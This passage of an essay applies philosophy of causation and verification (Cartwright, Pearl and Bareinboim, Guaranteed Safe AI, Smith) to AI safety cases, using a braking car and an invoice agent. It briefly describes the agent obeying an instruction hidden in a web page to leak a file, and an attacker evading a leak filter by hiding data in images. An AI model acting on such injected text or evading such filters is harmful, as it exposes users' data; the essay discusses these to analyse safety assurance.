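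Cartwright answered views like Woodward's in her 2009 address. She compared causal laws to levers and listed three ways of making sure that they don't break in use: maintaining that causal laws are generally tough enough, refusing to call a law causal unless it is, or pointing out that there is always some way to use even a glass lever. Woodward's definition is closest to the third, and Cartwright objects that this view can't justify the huge effort that goes into finding causal laws for practical use. The objection is a good one for safety cases. Under Woodward's definition, a relation counts as causal even if it holds under only a few gentle interventions, so an assessor who learns that a model is causal has learned almost nothing about the range over which it holds.

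She is less convincing when she argues that the distinction between causes and correlations hardly matters for action. A pilot, she says, can steer an aircraft by keeping a needle centred on a dial. The needle doesn't turn the aircraft, but the pilot always moves it with the controls, which also turn the aircraft, so the correlation is a good guide. But if the needle sticks in the centre, a pilot who knows only the correlation will think the aircraft is on course, whereas one who knows what moves the needle can suspect a fault. Safety engineers spend much of their time on such faults, and for that they need to know what causes what, even if the causal relations hold only over a limited range.

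### Changing one mechanism at a time

Pearl's do-operator gives correct predictions only if people can change one mechanism without disturbing the rest, a property philosophers call modularity. Woodward and the philosopher Daniel Hausman defended modularity in 1999 as part of what it means for separate equations to represent separate mechanisms. On the wider view behind this defence, as Cartwright summarises it, part of what makes something a cause is that manipulating it is a good way to change its effects.

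Hausman and Woodward also used modularity to support the causal Markov condition, which most methods for learning causal models from data rely on. Under this condition, a variable carries no further information about anything except its own effects once its direct causes are fixed. Roughly, they argue that if X doesn't cause Y and the direct causes of X are held fixed, any remaining variation in X comes from influences outside the model and can be treated as an intervention on X. By modularity, this intervention leaves the mechanism behind Y unchanged, and since X doesn't cause Y, Y doesn't respond. The remaining variation in X is therefore unrelated to Y, as the condition requires.

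Whether two failure probabilities can be multiplied depends on what causes the failures share. Suppose that in fog of a given density, a car's camera misses one pedestrian in a hundred, and so does its radar. If the failures have nothing in common except the fog, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. But if both failures come from the same software, this may happen once in a hundred.

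*Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (Cartwright, 2009), a 2002 reply that later became a book chapter, rejects modularity, the Markov condition and the inference between them. One of Cartwright's best-known examples is a factory process that produces a chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant exactly when it produces the chemical. Neither the chemical nor the pollutant causes the other, so the Markov condition implies that, given that the process is running, they appear together in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of runs, but they actually appear together in 80%. The variation in the chemical that remains when the process is running doesn't behave like an intervention, because the same chance event determines whether the pollutant appears.

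In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) granted that Cartwright's comments had exposed gaps in their argument. They rebuilt it, and they doubted her claim that the Markov condition typically fails when causes work only with some probability. A chemist would probably agree with them about a real factory. A reaction in the vat either starts or doesn't, and once the model includes that event as a variable, the chemical and the pollutant are independent given the reaction. Such an event usually exists for objects the size of a factory, though Cartwright needn't accept that it always does.

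This defence depends on the modeller already knowing which mechanisms share a part. Suppose a model of a fleet's cars has one equation for how hard they can brake and another for how sharply they can turn, each with a constant from track tests. The fleet's owner then fits harder tyres that last longer. A modeller who treats this as a change to braking alone will wrongly predict how sharply the cars can turn, because braking and turning both depend on the tyres. Adding grip as a variable that feeds into both equations makes the model modular again, but only somebody who already knew about this shared dependence would have thought of adding it.

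Cartwright argues in *Modularity* that not all causal systems are "epistemically convenient". In a convenient system, each cause can vary separately without any change in the laws, so an investigator can vary one at a time and watch what happens. Many engineered systems are convenient by design. Cars, for example, have two separate brake circuits so that a leak in one leaves the other working. The language model inside the invoice agent is much less convenient. If its developer retrains it to match records better, the training changes the same network that determines whether the agent obeys an instruction hidden in a web page. Nobody knows which variable in the model would correspond to grip.

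### Laws that nobody can apply

Realists about fundamental law object to a different part of Cartwright's view. In *For Fundamentalism*, Carl Hoefer defends the belief that some mathematical laws hold for all matter at all times and places, and says that solving Schrödinger's equation for the hydrogen atom did much to convince him. The equation has an exact solution for hydrogen, with energy levels of −13.6/n² electronvolts for n = 1, 2, 3, … An electron that drops from the third level to the second should give off 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) = 1.89 electronvolts as red light with a wavelength of 656 nanometres, and hydrogen does glow at that wavelength.

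Hoefer thinks that Cartwright's capacities can't do this. An electron and a proton have the capacity to attract each other, and from that alone we would expect them to collide. Explaining why they form a stable atom requires the equation. Nobody can solve it exactly for larger atoms, so physicists combine various approximations. Cartwright takes this as evidence that laws have limited reach, but Hoefer thinks the same law still holds and the complexity only hides it.

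Hoefer also discusses an example that Cartwright borrowed from the philosopher Otto Neurath for her argument about Newton's second law. A thousand-mark note falls in a city square and flutters far from where it started. Cartwright says physics has no model of wind acting on a floppy piece of paper, so anyone who infers the forces from the note's path has assumed the law, not tested it.

Stéphanie Ruphy, a French philosopher of science, argued in 2003 that the division between nomological machines and messy systems depends on the question one asks. For example, nobody can predict where in the square the banknote will land, but on a calm day almost anyone can predict that it will be down within ten minutes. Since the same note is predictable in one respect and not in another, it makes little sense to treat the square as a place where laws don't apply. In the same year Lawrence Sklar, a philosopher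 of physics, argued that scientists' use of many different concepts and methods is no reason to doubt that the basic laws of physics apply everywhere.

The philosopher Peter Lipton likewise noted that failure to model a situation doesn't rule out laws that we may never know. In *Reply*, her response to Lipton and two other critics, Cartwright largely agreed. She wrote that the evidence is "not compelling either way" and that she would bet on it staying that way for a very long time. She accepted that there is good evidence for the rule for adding forces, and doubted only that everything that moves a body is a force. She also agreed that believers in universal laws can follow her practical advice, which includes building situations where the laws we know apply.

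That is a large concession, and it makes the metaphysical dispute less urgent for safety. Even if a complete law exists, it doesn't help a verifier unless somebody can write it down and calculate with it. Nobody can do that for a busy street, whether Hoefer or Cartwright is right.

Cartwright made a smaller but more practical point in the same reply. Lipton had worried that perfect shielding is rare, so there should be hardly any regularities if her view is right. She answered that imperfect shielding gives imperfect regularities. Where there are rules for combining causes, a small disturbance generally makes a small difference, and people often know what counts as small. For example, a fairly hard shove may hardly affect a heavy machine, while a tiny virus can badly disrupt an organism. Engineers constantly judge how much shielding will be enough, and they are often right.

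A safety margin protects against omitted influences only where small causes have small effects. In this respect, a car's brakes are like the heavy machine. Slightly worn tyres lengthen the stop slightly, so a margin of a few metres covers many small influences that nobody listed. The invoice agent is more like the organism, because one sentence on a web page, a tiny part of what the agent reads in a day, may be enough to make it send a file to a stranger.

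### Carrying a result to another city

The most detailed reply comes from Pearl and the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim. They accept that no findings carry over to a new environment that is arbitrary or drastically different from the one studied. But in *External Validity* (2014), they complain that the literature contains many warnings about what might go wrong and little about when a transfer is justified. Researchers, they write, "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", so they set out to state those assumptions explicitly.

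Suppose tests in one city show that a car's emergency brake prevents a collision in 99% of emergencies on dry roads and in 90% on wet ones. The manufacturer wants to know how it will do in two other cities. Pearl and Bareinboim's basic transport formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here x is the use of the brake, y is a successful stop and z is the state of the road. P stands for probabilities in the test city and P\* for those in the new one, and Σ_z means that one adds up the terms for every state of the road. The success rates come from the tests, and the new city supplies only its weather. If emergencies are equally common in all weathers, then:

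- with 20% wet days, the success rate is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 90% = 97.2%
- with 60% wet days, it is 0.4 × 99% + 0.6 × 90% = 93.6%

The second city will have more than twice as many failures per emergency as the first, and the manufacturer can work this out without testing cars there.

People have reweighted averages like this for more than a century. The newer part of the theory explains when this is legitimate, using what Pearl and Bareinboim call selection diagrams. A selection diagram starts with a causal diagram that both settings share, here with arrows from road and brake to the outcome of the stop. It adds a node, S, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. In the example, S points to the state of the road because the cities have different weather. Leaving out an arrow from S to the outcome of the stop assumes that, on a given road surface,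 the brake works equally well in both cities.

The formula then follows in three steps. Being in the new city amounts to S having a particular value, s\*, so the quantity one wants is P(y | do(x), s\*). Splitting this up by the state of the road gives

Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s\*) P(z | do(x), s\*)

To get the formula, we drop s\* from the first factor, because the city affects the stop only through the road, and do(x) from the second, because braking doesn't change the weather.

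The choice of z matters. Pearl and Bareinboim give an example in which researchers want to apply a medical result from Los Angeles to New York and have data on people's language skills but not their ages. Age affects how people respond to the treatment, while language skill is only correlated with age. If language skills differ between the cities, the data on skills can't show whether the researchers should adjust the result. They should if New Yorkers are older or younger, but not if the ages are the same and New Yorkers learn languages earlier.

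A similar case arises for the car if its logs record whether the windscreen wipers are on but not whether the road is wet. In the test city, the wipers are on exactly when the road is wet. In the new city, they are on in 60% of emergencies. If rain accounts for all of these, the success rate is 93.6%. If it rains in only 20% of emergencies and the wipers are otherwise on for dust, the rate is 97.2%. To tell which rate applies, somebody has to know why the wipers are on, and more wiper data won't show that.

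Even with the right diagram, the formula gives no answer in two situations. One is when the new setting includes a condition that the tests didn't. Suppose that 75% of emergencies in a city happen on dry roads, 20% on wet roads and 5% on ice. The formula requires a success rate for ice, which the tests didn't measure. The dry and wet terms add up to 92.25%, so the overall success rate is between 92.25% and 97.25%, depending on what happens on ice. This range is useful, but one can calculate it only after realising that there will be ice and estimating the share of emergencies that will happen on it.

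In the other situation, the mechanism has changed. Suppose pedestrians in the new city step out closer to the cars, so that the brake prevents a collision in only 97% of emergencies on dry roads and 80% on wet ones. With 20% wet days, the true success rate is 93.6%, but the formula still gives 97.2%. A correct diagram would have an S arrow to the outcome of the stop, and under the theory the formula would then not be justified. But if the modeller leaves the arrow out, they can't detect the mistake from the test results or the weather records.

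The theory can cope with some cases of what Cartwright calls fragility, in which people bring about changes by using a causal relation. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, a trial shows that a drug's effect on cholesterol is a good guide to its effect on heart disease. Drug companies then bring out other products that lower cholesterol, and the way cholesterol responds to the original drug changes. The researchers can still work out the drug's effect on heart disease if they reweight the trial results by P\*(z | x), the new distribution of cholesterol levels among people who take the drug. This works as long as only cholesterol's response to the drug has changed, and the researchers have to know that this is the case.

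### The argument over randomised trials

Pearl and Cartwright debated these methods in 2018, after the economist Angus Deaton and Cartwright had published an article against giving randomised controlled trials a special status. Deaton and Cartwright argued that a trial gives good evidence that a treatment worked for the people in it, but that concluding "it will work here" takes a good deal of other knowledge.

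Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, welcomed the attack on trials but was puzzled that the critics had made so little use of his theory. They had described it accurately, but objected that it requires a complete and correct account of the causal structure, which trials are meant to make unnecessary. Pearl replied that researchers need a different and easier kind of knowledge. A trial protects them from their ignorance of why some people choose a treatment and others don't, whereas the transport formula requires them to know how two populations differ. They may know a lot about that, for instance because they partly control who enters a trial.

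Pearl also appealed to a mathematical result called completeness. If the procedure that he and Bareinboim developed can't derive a causal effect from a given selection diagram and the available data, no other method can derive it from them either. So nobody can reject the theory for assuming too much, because any rival method will need the same assumptions or others in their place. Pearl therefore considers the problem of generalising "solved".

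Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, were happy to recommend the theory, with caveats. They caution that researchers must know which mechanisms are the same in both places, as well as some of the differences, because each missing S arrow represents a claim that a mechanism is the same. They also note that the theorems give the facts that must hold for a prediction to be right, while they are concerned with what justifies believing those facts. That justification takes theory and many kinds of evidence, and they doubt that formalizing the problem can replace the hard thinking.

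They add that causal laws can change when a programme grows. Their example is a trial of fertiliser among cocoa farmers. Each farmer who uses it harvests and earns more. But if every farmer uses it, the extra cocoa pushes down the price, and farmers as a group can end up poorer. If the harvest grows by 10% and the price falls by 15%, for example, their total income falls by 6.5%. A defender of Pearl's approach could add the price to the diagram. But the trial was too small to move the price, so, as in the ice example, there is no data on how the price responds when every farmer uses fertiliser.

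In *Comments On*, his response to their article, the economist Guido Imbens is less worried than they are about how economists use randomised experiments, and he is optimistic about research on improving them.

Pearl seems to be right about the mathematics, and his critics don't dispute it. But the problem is solved only if it is defined as working out what follows from a selection diagram. Deaton and Cartwright are asking how people can justify the diagram, and a completeness theorem can't be used to justify it because the theorem takes the diagram as given.

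The theory still helps someone review a safety case. A selection diagram replaces the general worry that the new city may be different, which is hard to act on, with specific claims that a reviewer can check, one for each missing arrow. For the emergency brake, a reviewer who sees no arrow from S to the outcome of the stop can ask whether anyone has watched how pedestrians cross the road in the new city.

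### How much can anyone know beforehand?

Both sides therefore agree that people must know where two settings differ before they can carry a result from one to the other. Pearl and Bareinboim say their method relies on enough background knowledge to tell, at least qualitatively, where the differences may lie. They admit that this demands more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram for a single setting.

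For a car in a new city, the manufacturer can get much of this knowledge. It can look up the weather, measure the friction of the roads and film a few hundred crossings. It will discover some differences only after the cars arrive, and what it learns can go out of date, but it knows roughly what to look for.

The invoice agent's makers are in a much worse position. Pearl and Bareinboim's definition requires an arrow from S to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. Between a test environment and the live internet, that could include what a button does, who can open a folder and what a supplier's page contains, so an honest modeller will draw arrows almost everywhere. If every variable has an arrow, nothing carries over from the tests under the theory, and the makers have to establish the result again in the new setting. The modeller can get a more useful answer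 by leaving arrows out, but has to justify each omission.

Like ordinary causal models, selection diagrams also have difficulty representing new kinds of entities. S can point only to variables already in the diagram, so it can't mark a kind of service that didn't exist during testing.

The formula treats P\*(z) as a measurable fact about the new setting, but attackers, unlike weather, can change it to exploit a weakness. Suppose the agent's email filter catches 99.9% of leaks in plain text but only 60% of those hidden in images, and images make up 1% of the test messages. The filter's overall score is then about 99.5%. An attacker who learns of the weakness will use only images, and the rate will drop to 60%. When there are attackers, the safer figure to quote is the lowest success rate for any kind of message. The company can quote it without predicting how often each kind will occur, but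 only if it has tested every kind an attacker might think of.

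## What does a safety guarantee relative to a world model say?

The invoice agent's makers can test how well their filter catches the kinds of leak they thought of. For powerful systems, some AI researchers also want a proof that the system won't cause harm, or at least a proven limit on how likely harm is. Such a proof has to be about a world model, a mathematical description of the environment.

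### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe the best-known proposal of this kind. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and its lead author worked at ARIA, a British research funder with a programme along the same lines. The proposal has three parts:

- The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
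- The safety specification states formally which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can audit.

The paper argues that testing alone can't give enough confidence. If an automated car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, which is an example of Cartwright's fragility. The paper takes civil engineering as its model of success. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. Bridges are a favourable case, though, because steel doesn't adapt to engineers' assumptions the way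 human drivers may adapt to automated cars.

Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. It could check that the car's software commands full braking whenever the sensors report an obstacle within 40 m, or that none of the invoice agent's outgoing emails contains a customer's name. But people care about whether the car hits someone and whether an outsider learns who the customers are. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want guarantees about outcomes, and they need the world model to predict the effects of a given output. Producing an output is an intervention in the world, so the model has to be causal.

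Their definition of a guaranteed safe system accordingly requires the world model to cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that matter to the safety specification. Where feasible, the model should also over-approximate these effects, allowing for more than can really happen.

The condition doesn't require a complete model of the world. A model for braking can ignore the colour of the car, but it can't ignore ice, even if nobody thought of it. The definition requires an adequate model for a guarantee, but the verifier takes the model as given. If a relevant variable is missing, the system isn't guaranteed safe under the definition, but its certificate looks the same as a valid one.

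Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read and check. The levels in between include various kinds of testing and, at level 9, a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. They suggest that AI might be able to do much of the specialist work of finding proofs. People wouldn't have to trust that AI, because proofs are much easier to check than to find. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, but nobody has a similar program for checking a world model against the world.

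### Six levels of world model

The paper also ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if someone managed to build them. The last column applies these levels to the car.

| Level | World model | A version for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the design | A network that learned to drive from recorded trips |
| 1 | A learned simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | A network that predicts video of the road after each action |
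| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it takes known scientific models seriously enough | A program that proposes braking models and ought to rank the textbook formula highly |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The braking equations, after an audit by tyre and brake engineers |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics | Friction values that somebody has derived from the physics of rubber, water and asphalt |
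| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | A proof that the software never orders braking and acceleration at once |

Levels 0 and 5 both do without a world model, but for opposite reasons. A Level 0 system depends on assumptions that nobody has written down, while a Level 5 claim needs no assumptions about the environment. A Level 5 claim must therefore hold in every possible world, which rules out most claims about outcomes. For example, no claim that the car stops within 40 m can hold in every world, because in some of them the road is covered in ice. The claims that do hold are mostly about inputs and outputs, and the world model was supposed to allow guarantees that go further than that.

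Level 4 relies on the idea of a sound abstraction. An abstraction replaces a detailed description with a coarser one that is easier to calculate with. It is sound if the coarse description never rules out anything that the detailed one allows. So if nothing bad can happen under the coarse description, nothing bad can happen under the detailed one either.

Suppose an engineer tracks the car's speed only in bands of 1 m/s. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, a second of full braking reduces the speed by about 3.9 m/s, so a car in the band from 14 to 15 m/s slows to between 10.1 and 11.1 m/s. A sound rule must allow for both the band from 10 to 11 m/s and the band from 11 to 12 m/s. A rule that allowed only the lower band would be unsound, because a car that starts at 14.99 m/s ends up in the higher one.

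In symbols, let X be the set of detailed states and let f give, for each state, the probabilities of the states that may follow. Let A be the set of coarse states, let a assign to each detailed state the coarse states that describe it, and let g be the coarse rule for what follows what. The abstraction is sound if

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

where one reads each side from left to right. On the left, the car brakes for a second and then somebody looks up its speed band. On the right, somebody looks up the band first and then applies the coarse rule. The sign ⪯ means, roughly, that the right side allows for everything on the left.

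Both sides of this formula are descriptions. If f describes braking on wet asphalt, the engineer can prove that the rule with two bands is sound. On ice, a car at 14.5 m/s would slow only to 13.5 m/s, which the rule forbids. The proof would still be correct, because f does not describe braking on ice.

At Level 4, f is fundamental physics, which does cover ice. Dalrymple and colleagues think there is good reason to believe that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains. Quantum gravity, for instance, seems irrelevant to today's AI systems. Cartwright would call this belief a leap of faith, but even someone who shares it faces two practical problems. The computation required is immense, and physics doesn't determine the starting conditions, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Nobody can deduce from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic to humans,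 because that depends on what human cells are like. Similarly, physics gives the friction of ice but not where there is ice tonight. People have to find that out by observation, and they may miss something.

### Engineered parts, people and economies

Dalrymple and colleagues think that engineers can write an adequate world model by hand where the operating environment is known or controllable. They cite work on controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars, and say that this approach would give a model at Level 4 or 5. For the car, Level 3 seems closer, because the formula for braking distance follows from mechanics but the friction value of 0.4 comes from measurements on particular stretches of asphalt.

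They are more doubtful about systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, where people may be unable to build a sufficiently accurate model by hand. A machine would then have to produce the model. Language models could write it as a program that people can read, though the main difficulty is likely to be accuracy. The model could also be learned from data. Many learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations, so the paper favours methods that retain a range of theories and weight each by how well it fits the data.

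People are the hardest part to model. The paper says it is dubious that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and that such a model would itself amount to a human-level AI. It suggests listing what people might do without predicting which they will do. A model of a pedestrian at the kerb could allow her to wait, walk or run, and the verifier would have to show that the car is safe in each case. Designers might also mix levels within one system, modelling the sensors at Level 5 and using something much weaker for social phenomena. The guarantee for the whole system is then no better than its weakest necessary part, which for a car in a city is probably the model of pedestrians and for the invoice agent is nearly everything.

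The paper gives several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. A world model can include a probability that it is wrong, which weakens the guarantee by a corresponding amount. An AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

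The argument from dangerous AI is weak. A plan needs only one route that works, and whoever carries it out can correct it along the way, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover every route to harm in advance. The point about explicit assumptions is good, but a model makes explicit only what its makers put into it, and the invoice agent's safety case left out the assumption that there were no shared folders.

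Because the world model may be wrong, the authors' design for an automated car includes runtime monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that takes over if they don't. The car needs a backup because switching off its controller while it is moving would be dangerous. The backup has a smaller specification to meet, and its own world model makes weaker assumptions about the environment.

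*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) explains why such monitoring is necessary. Better calibration, meaning a closer match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, doesn't add a missing variable or correct a wrong structure. A model that includes only wet and dry roads can have perfectly calibrated probabilities for rain and still assign no probability to ice.

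### Structural causal world models

In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues (2026) at the University of York make a proposal closer to current engineering practice. An operational design domain usually lists conditions without showing how one affects another. The researchers turn these conditions into variables of a structural causal model, covering the environment, the context and the system's own internal state. The model combines fixed constraints, probabilities and causal dependencies in a form that a machine can check.

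In the blog post *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) explains why a model that merely predicts well isn't enough. Such a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know how safety changes when visibility gets worse or a sensor degrades, and what the system should then do.

For the braking example, a model of this kind might have arrows from a clear night sky and the air temperature to the temperature of the road surface, from there to ice, and from ice to friction. Engineers could use it for several jobs:

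- **Hazard analysis.** They follow the arrows backwards from a collision and arrive at the clear sky, which a list with only air temperature leaves out.
- **Requirements.** At 15 m/s, the car has 32.5 m of its 40 m sensor range left when the brakes bite, so it needs a friction of at least 0.36 to stop in time. On ice, with a friction of 0.1, the car must go no faster than 8.3 m/s (30 km/h).
- **Runtime monitoring.** The car estimates friction from the slip of its tyres and slows down when the estimate falls below 0.36.

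Unlike a thermometer, the friction monitor detects the loss of grip caused by spilled diesel or wet leaves. The car can therefore react to causes that nobody listed, as long as they act through a variable it measures. But it can't measure the friction of the road 30 m ahead, and measuring friction doesn't help with a pedestrian who steps out at 10 m.

The published examples all come from automated driving and focus on hazard analysis and deriving safety requirements. Zou and colleagues describe their method as domain-independent, but driving examples can't show how well it would work for an agent on the internet. The researchers propose the model as a basis for verifying probabilistic guarantees and for runtime monitoring, which they hope will counteract the AI's remaining weaknesses. Zou begins the post by asking how engineers can know that the model is adequate, but doesn't settle the question.

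Simon Burton, who also worked on the York proposal, had earlier put the difficulty in a formula. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) writes the safety requirement for a learned component as a contract:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here A stands for the assumptions about the environment, M(i) is the component's output, and G is what the output must guarantee. Burton says that engineers can't in practice prove this for all inputs, so they must infer it from samples. They also can't know exactly how often each input occurs on real roads. He adds that they need a separate argument that the assumptions are valid and remain so during operation, which his paper does not cover.

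The arrow in the contract means "if–then", and an if–then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. A collision on ice therefore doesn't break a contract that assumes there is no ice. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 emergency stops, 50 of them on ice, and 30 of those 50 end in a collision. If every other stop succeeds, the fleet has met its contract in all 950 stops without ice, even though 3% of its emergency stops ended in a collision.

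### What a proof certifies

On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who assessed the report didn't believe it, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up the rising moon. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that a proof that the station's software was correct wouldn't have prevented the false alarm, because the designers' model of the sky didn't include a moon that reflected radar.

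Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, places a model between a computer program and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs and descriptions relate to a model. He says there is no such theory of how the model relates to the world. A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, both written in terms of the same model, so Smith wants to call the result "relative consistency". Simulation has the same limit, since a simulator is also built from a model.

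The specification can also fail to capture what people want. In one of Smith's examples, a program must find two numbers whose product is a given number. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification. If the programmer forbids the number 1, it can return −1 and −14.

Others who work on software and safety agree with much of this. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) defends verification while accepting that proving theorems about the real world means proving them about mathematical models, which people then use to make predictions they can check.

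Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, thinks that Smith goes too far. Some programs have purely mathematical tasks, and one can prove that they do what people want, provided that the hardware works. Ladkin also denies that leaving things out must distort. Someone who calls a jacket red without mentioning its size says nothing false. He is right about descriptions, but an omitted condition can make a causal prediction false. The claim that a car will stop within 29 m, for example, is false if the road is icy. Ladkin accepts that it may be impossible to establish precisely that a missile warning system does what its users intend.

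The braking example shows how much a proof can do and where it stops. The car's total stopping distance is 0.5v + v²/(2μg), which rises with speed and falls with friction. The worst case that the model allows is therefore 15 m/s on a wet road. The car needs 36.2 m there, so it stops within 40 m at every permitted speed. No number of track tests could cover every speed, so the proof is a real gain. But each of the following assumptions stands outside it:

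| Assumption outside the proof | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The sensors detect every obstacle at 40 m | Fog cuts their range to 35 m |
| The obstacle is already in the lane at that distance and stays still | A pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead |
| The brakes bite within half a second | An overloaded computer takes 0.8 s, and the car needs 40.7 m |
| The true speed is at most 15 m/s | The speed sensor shows 15 m/s at a true 16 m/s, and the car needs 40.6 m |
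| Friction is at least 0.4 | There is ice or diesel on the road |
| The road is level | On a wet 5% downhill slope, the car needs 40.3 m |
| The brakes can use all the available friction | One brake circuit has failed |
| The car runs the software that the verifier checked | An update has changed it |
| Stopping short of the obstacle is enough for safety | A lorry runs into the car from behind |

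Engineers can move some of these assumptions inside the proof. If they add slope to the model and allow downhill grades of up to 4%, the worst case rises to 39.4 m and the proof still works. The proof then assumes that no road in the domain is steeper than 4%, instead of assuming that the road is level. This is still a claim about the world, but engineers can check it on a map.

Ladkin suggests writing such conditions into the specification, as in "either the hardware has failed or the car stops in time". This helps investigators after an accident. If the car hits a stationary obstacle despite a correct proof, at least one assumption was false, so they don't need to look for a mistake in the arithmetic.

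The method works best in what Smith, using computer scientist Terry Winograd's term, calls systematic domains, where the relevant objects and relationships are clear and regular. His examples include warehouse inventories and the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport. He puts conflict negotiation at the other extreme, and the invoice agent does something close to that when it settles a dispute with a supplier. The agent's makers could prove that the filter blocks every email containing a name from the customer list. But the proof would not cover the assumption that data can leave only by email, and they have no map to check that assumption against.

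## Can a model that allows for its own ignorance avoid the problem?

Engineers who know that their model is incomplete can leave the unknown parts open and try to prove that the system is safe whatever they turn out to be. For example, if they don't know how slippery tonight's road is, they can prove that the car stops on any surface whose friction is above some low value. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI rely on this idea when critics object that no model matches the world.

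### Sound models and exact models

One of those critics, Andrew Dickson, argues in passages quoted in Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that proofs will apply at best to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but nobody had proved anything about the landing itself, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson adds that a proof about physical events needs detailed data on the starting conditions as well as a model. He thinks that finding out how harmful a new virus is would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level.

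Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal who now directs ARIA's programme, accepts that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect. She replies that the model has to be sound, meaning that everything in it is true, but needn't be exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature stays below 50, whatever the actual value. Such a model also needs less data about the starting conditions, because it only has to set bounds on the result.

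A model can leave something open in several ways, which support different conclusions. An ordinary probabilistic model might assign an 80% probability to a road friction of 0.7 and 20% to 0.4. A nondeterministic model, like the one that lets a pedestrian wait, walk or run, gives a set of possibilities without probabilities, such as any friction from 0.3 to 0.7.

Imprecise probability lies between these two and uses a range of probabilities. Suppose an emergency stop fails 60% of the time on ice and 0.1% of the time elsewhere, and we know only that between 1% and 5% of stops on winter nights happen on ice. The chance that a stop fails on a winter night is then between 0.7% and 3.1%, and a cautious verifier uses 3.1%.

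All these methods can produce an over-approximation, a model that allows everything that can happen and usually more. If the friction of a road varies between 0.4 and 0.65, a model with a range from 0.3 to 0.7 over-approximates it. Whatever is safe throughout the wider range is also safe on the road.

Ammann applies this to Dickson's virus. She says that to guarantee a virus can't infect people, one "just" has to check whether any pairing of its proteins with those on the surface of human cells would let it in. This doesn't require simulating a body, so it's a good answer to the claim that only a full simulation would do. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which need to enter cells too, but Ammann accepts that. However, it covers only infection, and DNA can do harm in other ways, for example if somebody puts a gene for a toxin into bacteria.

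Ammann's other example doesn't fully support her argument. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, and the hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers represented it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. As Ammann notes, nobody had certified how large the error from this simplification could be. Losing a point because the springs are wrong does little harm, so the robot's success is evidence that rough models can be useful, but not that they are sound.

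### What wider bounds cost

For the car from the small safety case, the total stopping distance must not exceed the 40 m that it can see:

0.5v + v²/(2μg) ≤ 40

where μ is now the lowest friction that the model allows. The table gives the highest such speed for four choices of μ.

| Lowest friction assumed | Highest safe speed | Time to drive 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15.8 m/s (57 km/h) | 11 minutes |
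| 0.3 | 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) | 12 minutes |
| 0.1 | 8.3 m/s (30 km/h) | 20 minutes |
| 0.05 | 6.0 m/s (22 km/h) | 28 minutes |

If the brakes acted instantly, the speeds for bounds of 0.3 and 0.05 would be about 15 and 6 m/s. A bound of 0.3 covers wet asphalt with some margin. A bound of 0.05 also covers most ice, but it makes every trip take more than twice as long, even in summer. A bound of zero is sound on every road, but the car could then never move.

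Wide bounds on human behaviour are even more restrictive. Suppose the model allows a pedestrian on the kerb to step out 2 m in front of the car at any moment. On wet asphalt, the car then has to pass everyone on the kerb at 2.4 m/s or less, which is jogging pace. Human drivers go much faster because hardly anyone steps out like that. A nondeterministic model can't express how rare this is. An imprecise probability could put a bound on it, such as "at most one pedestrian in a million", but someone would have to justify that bound.

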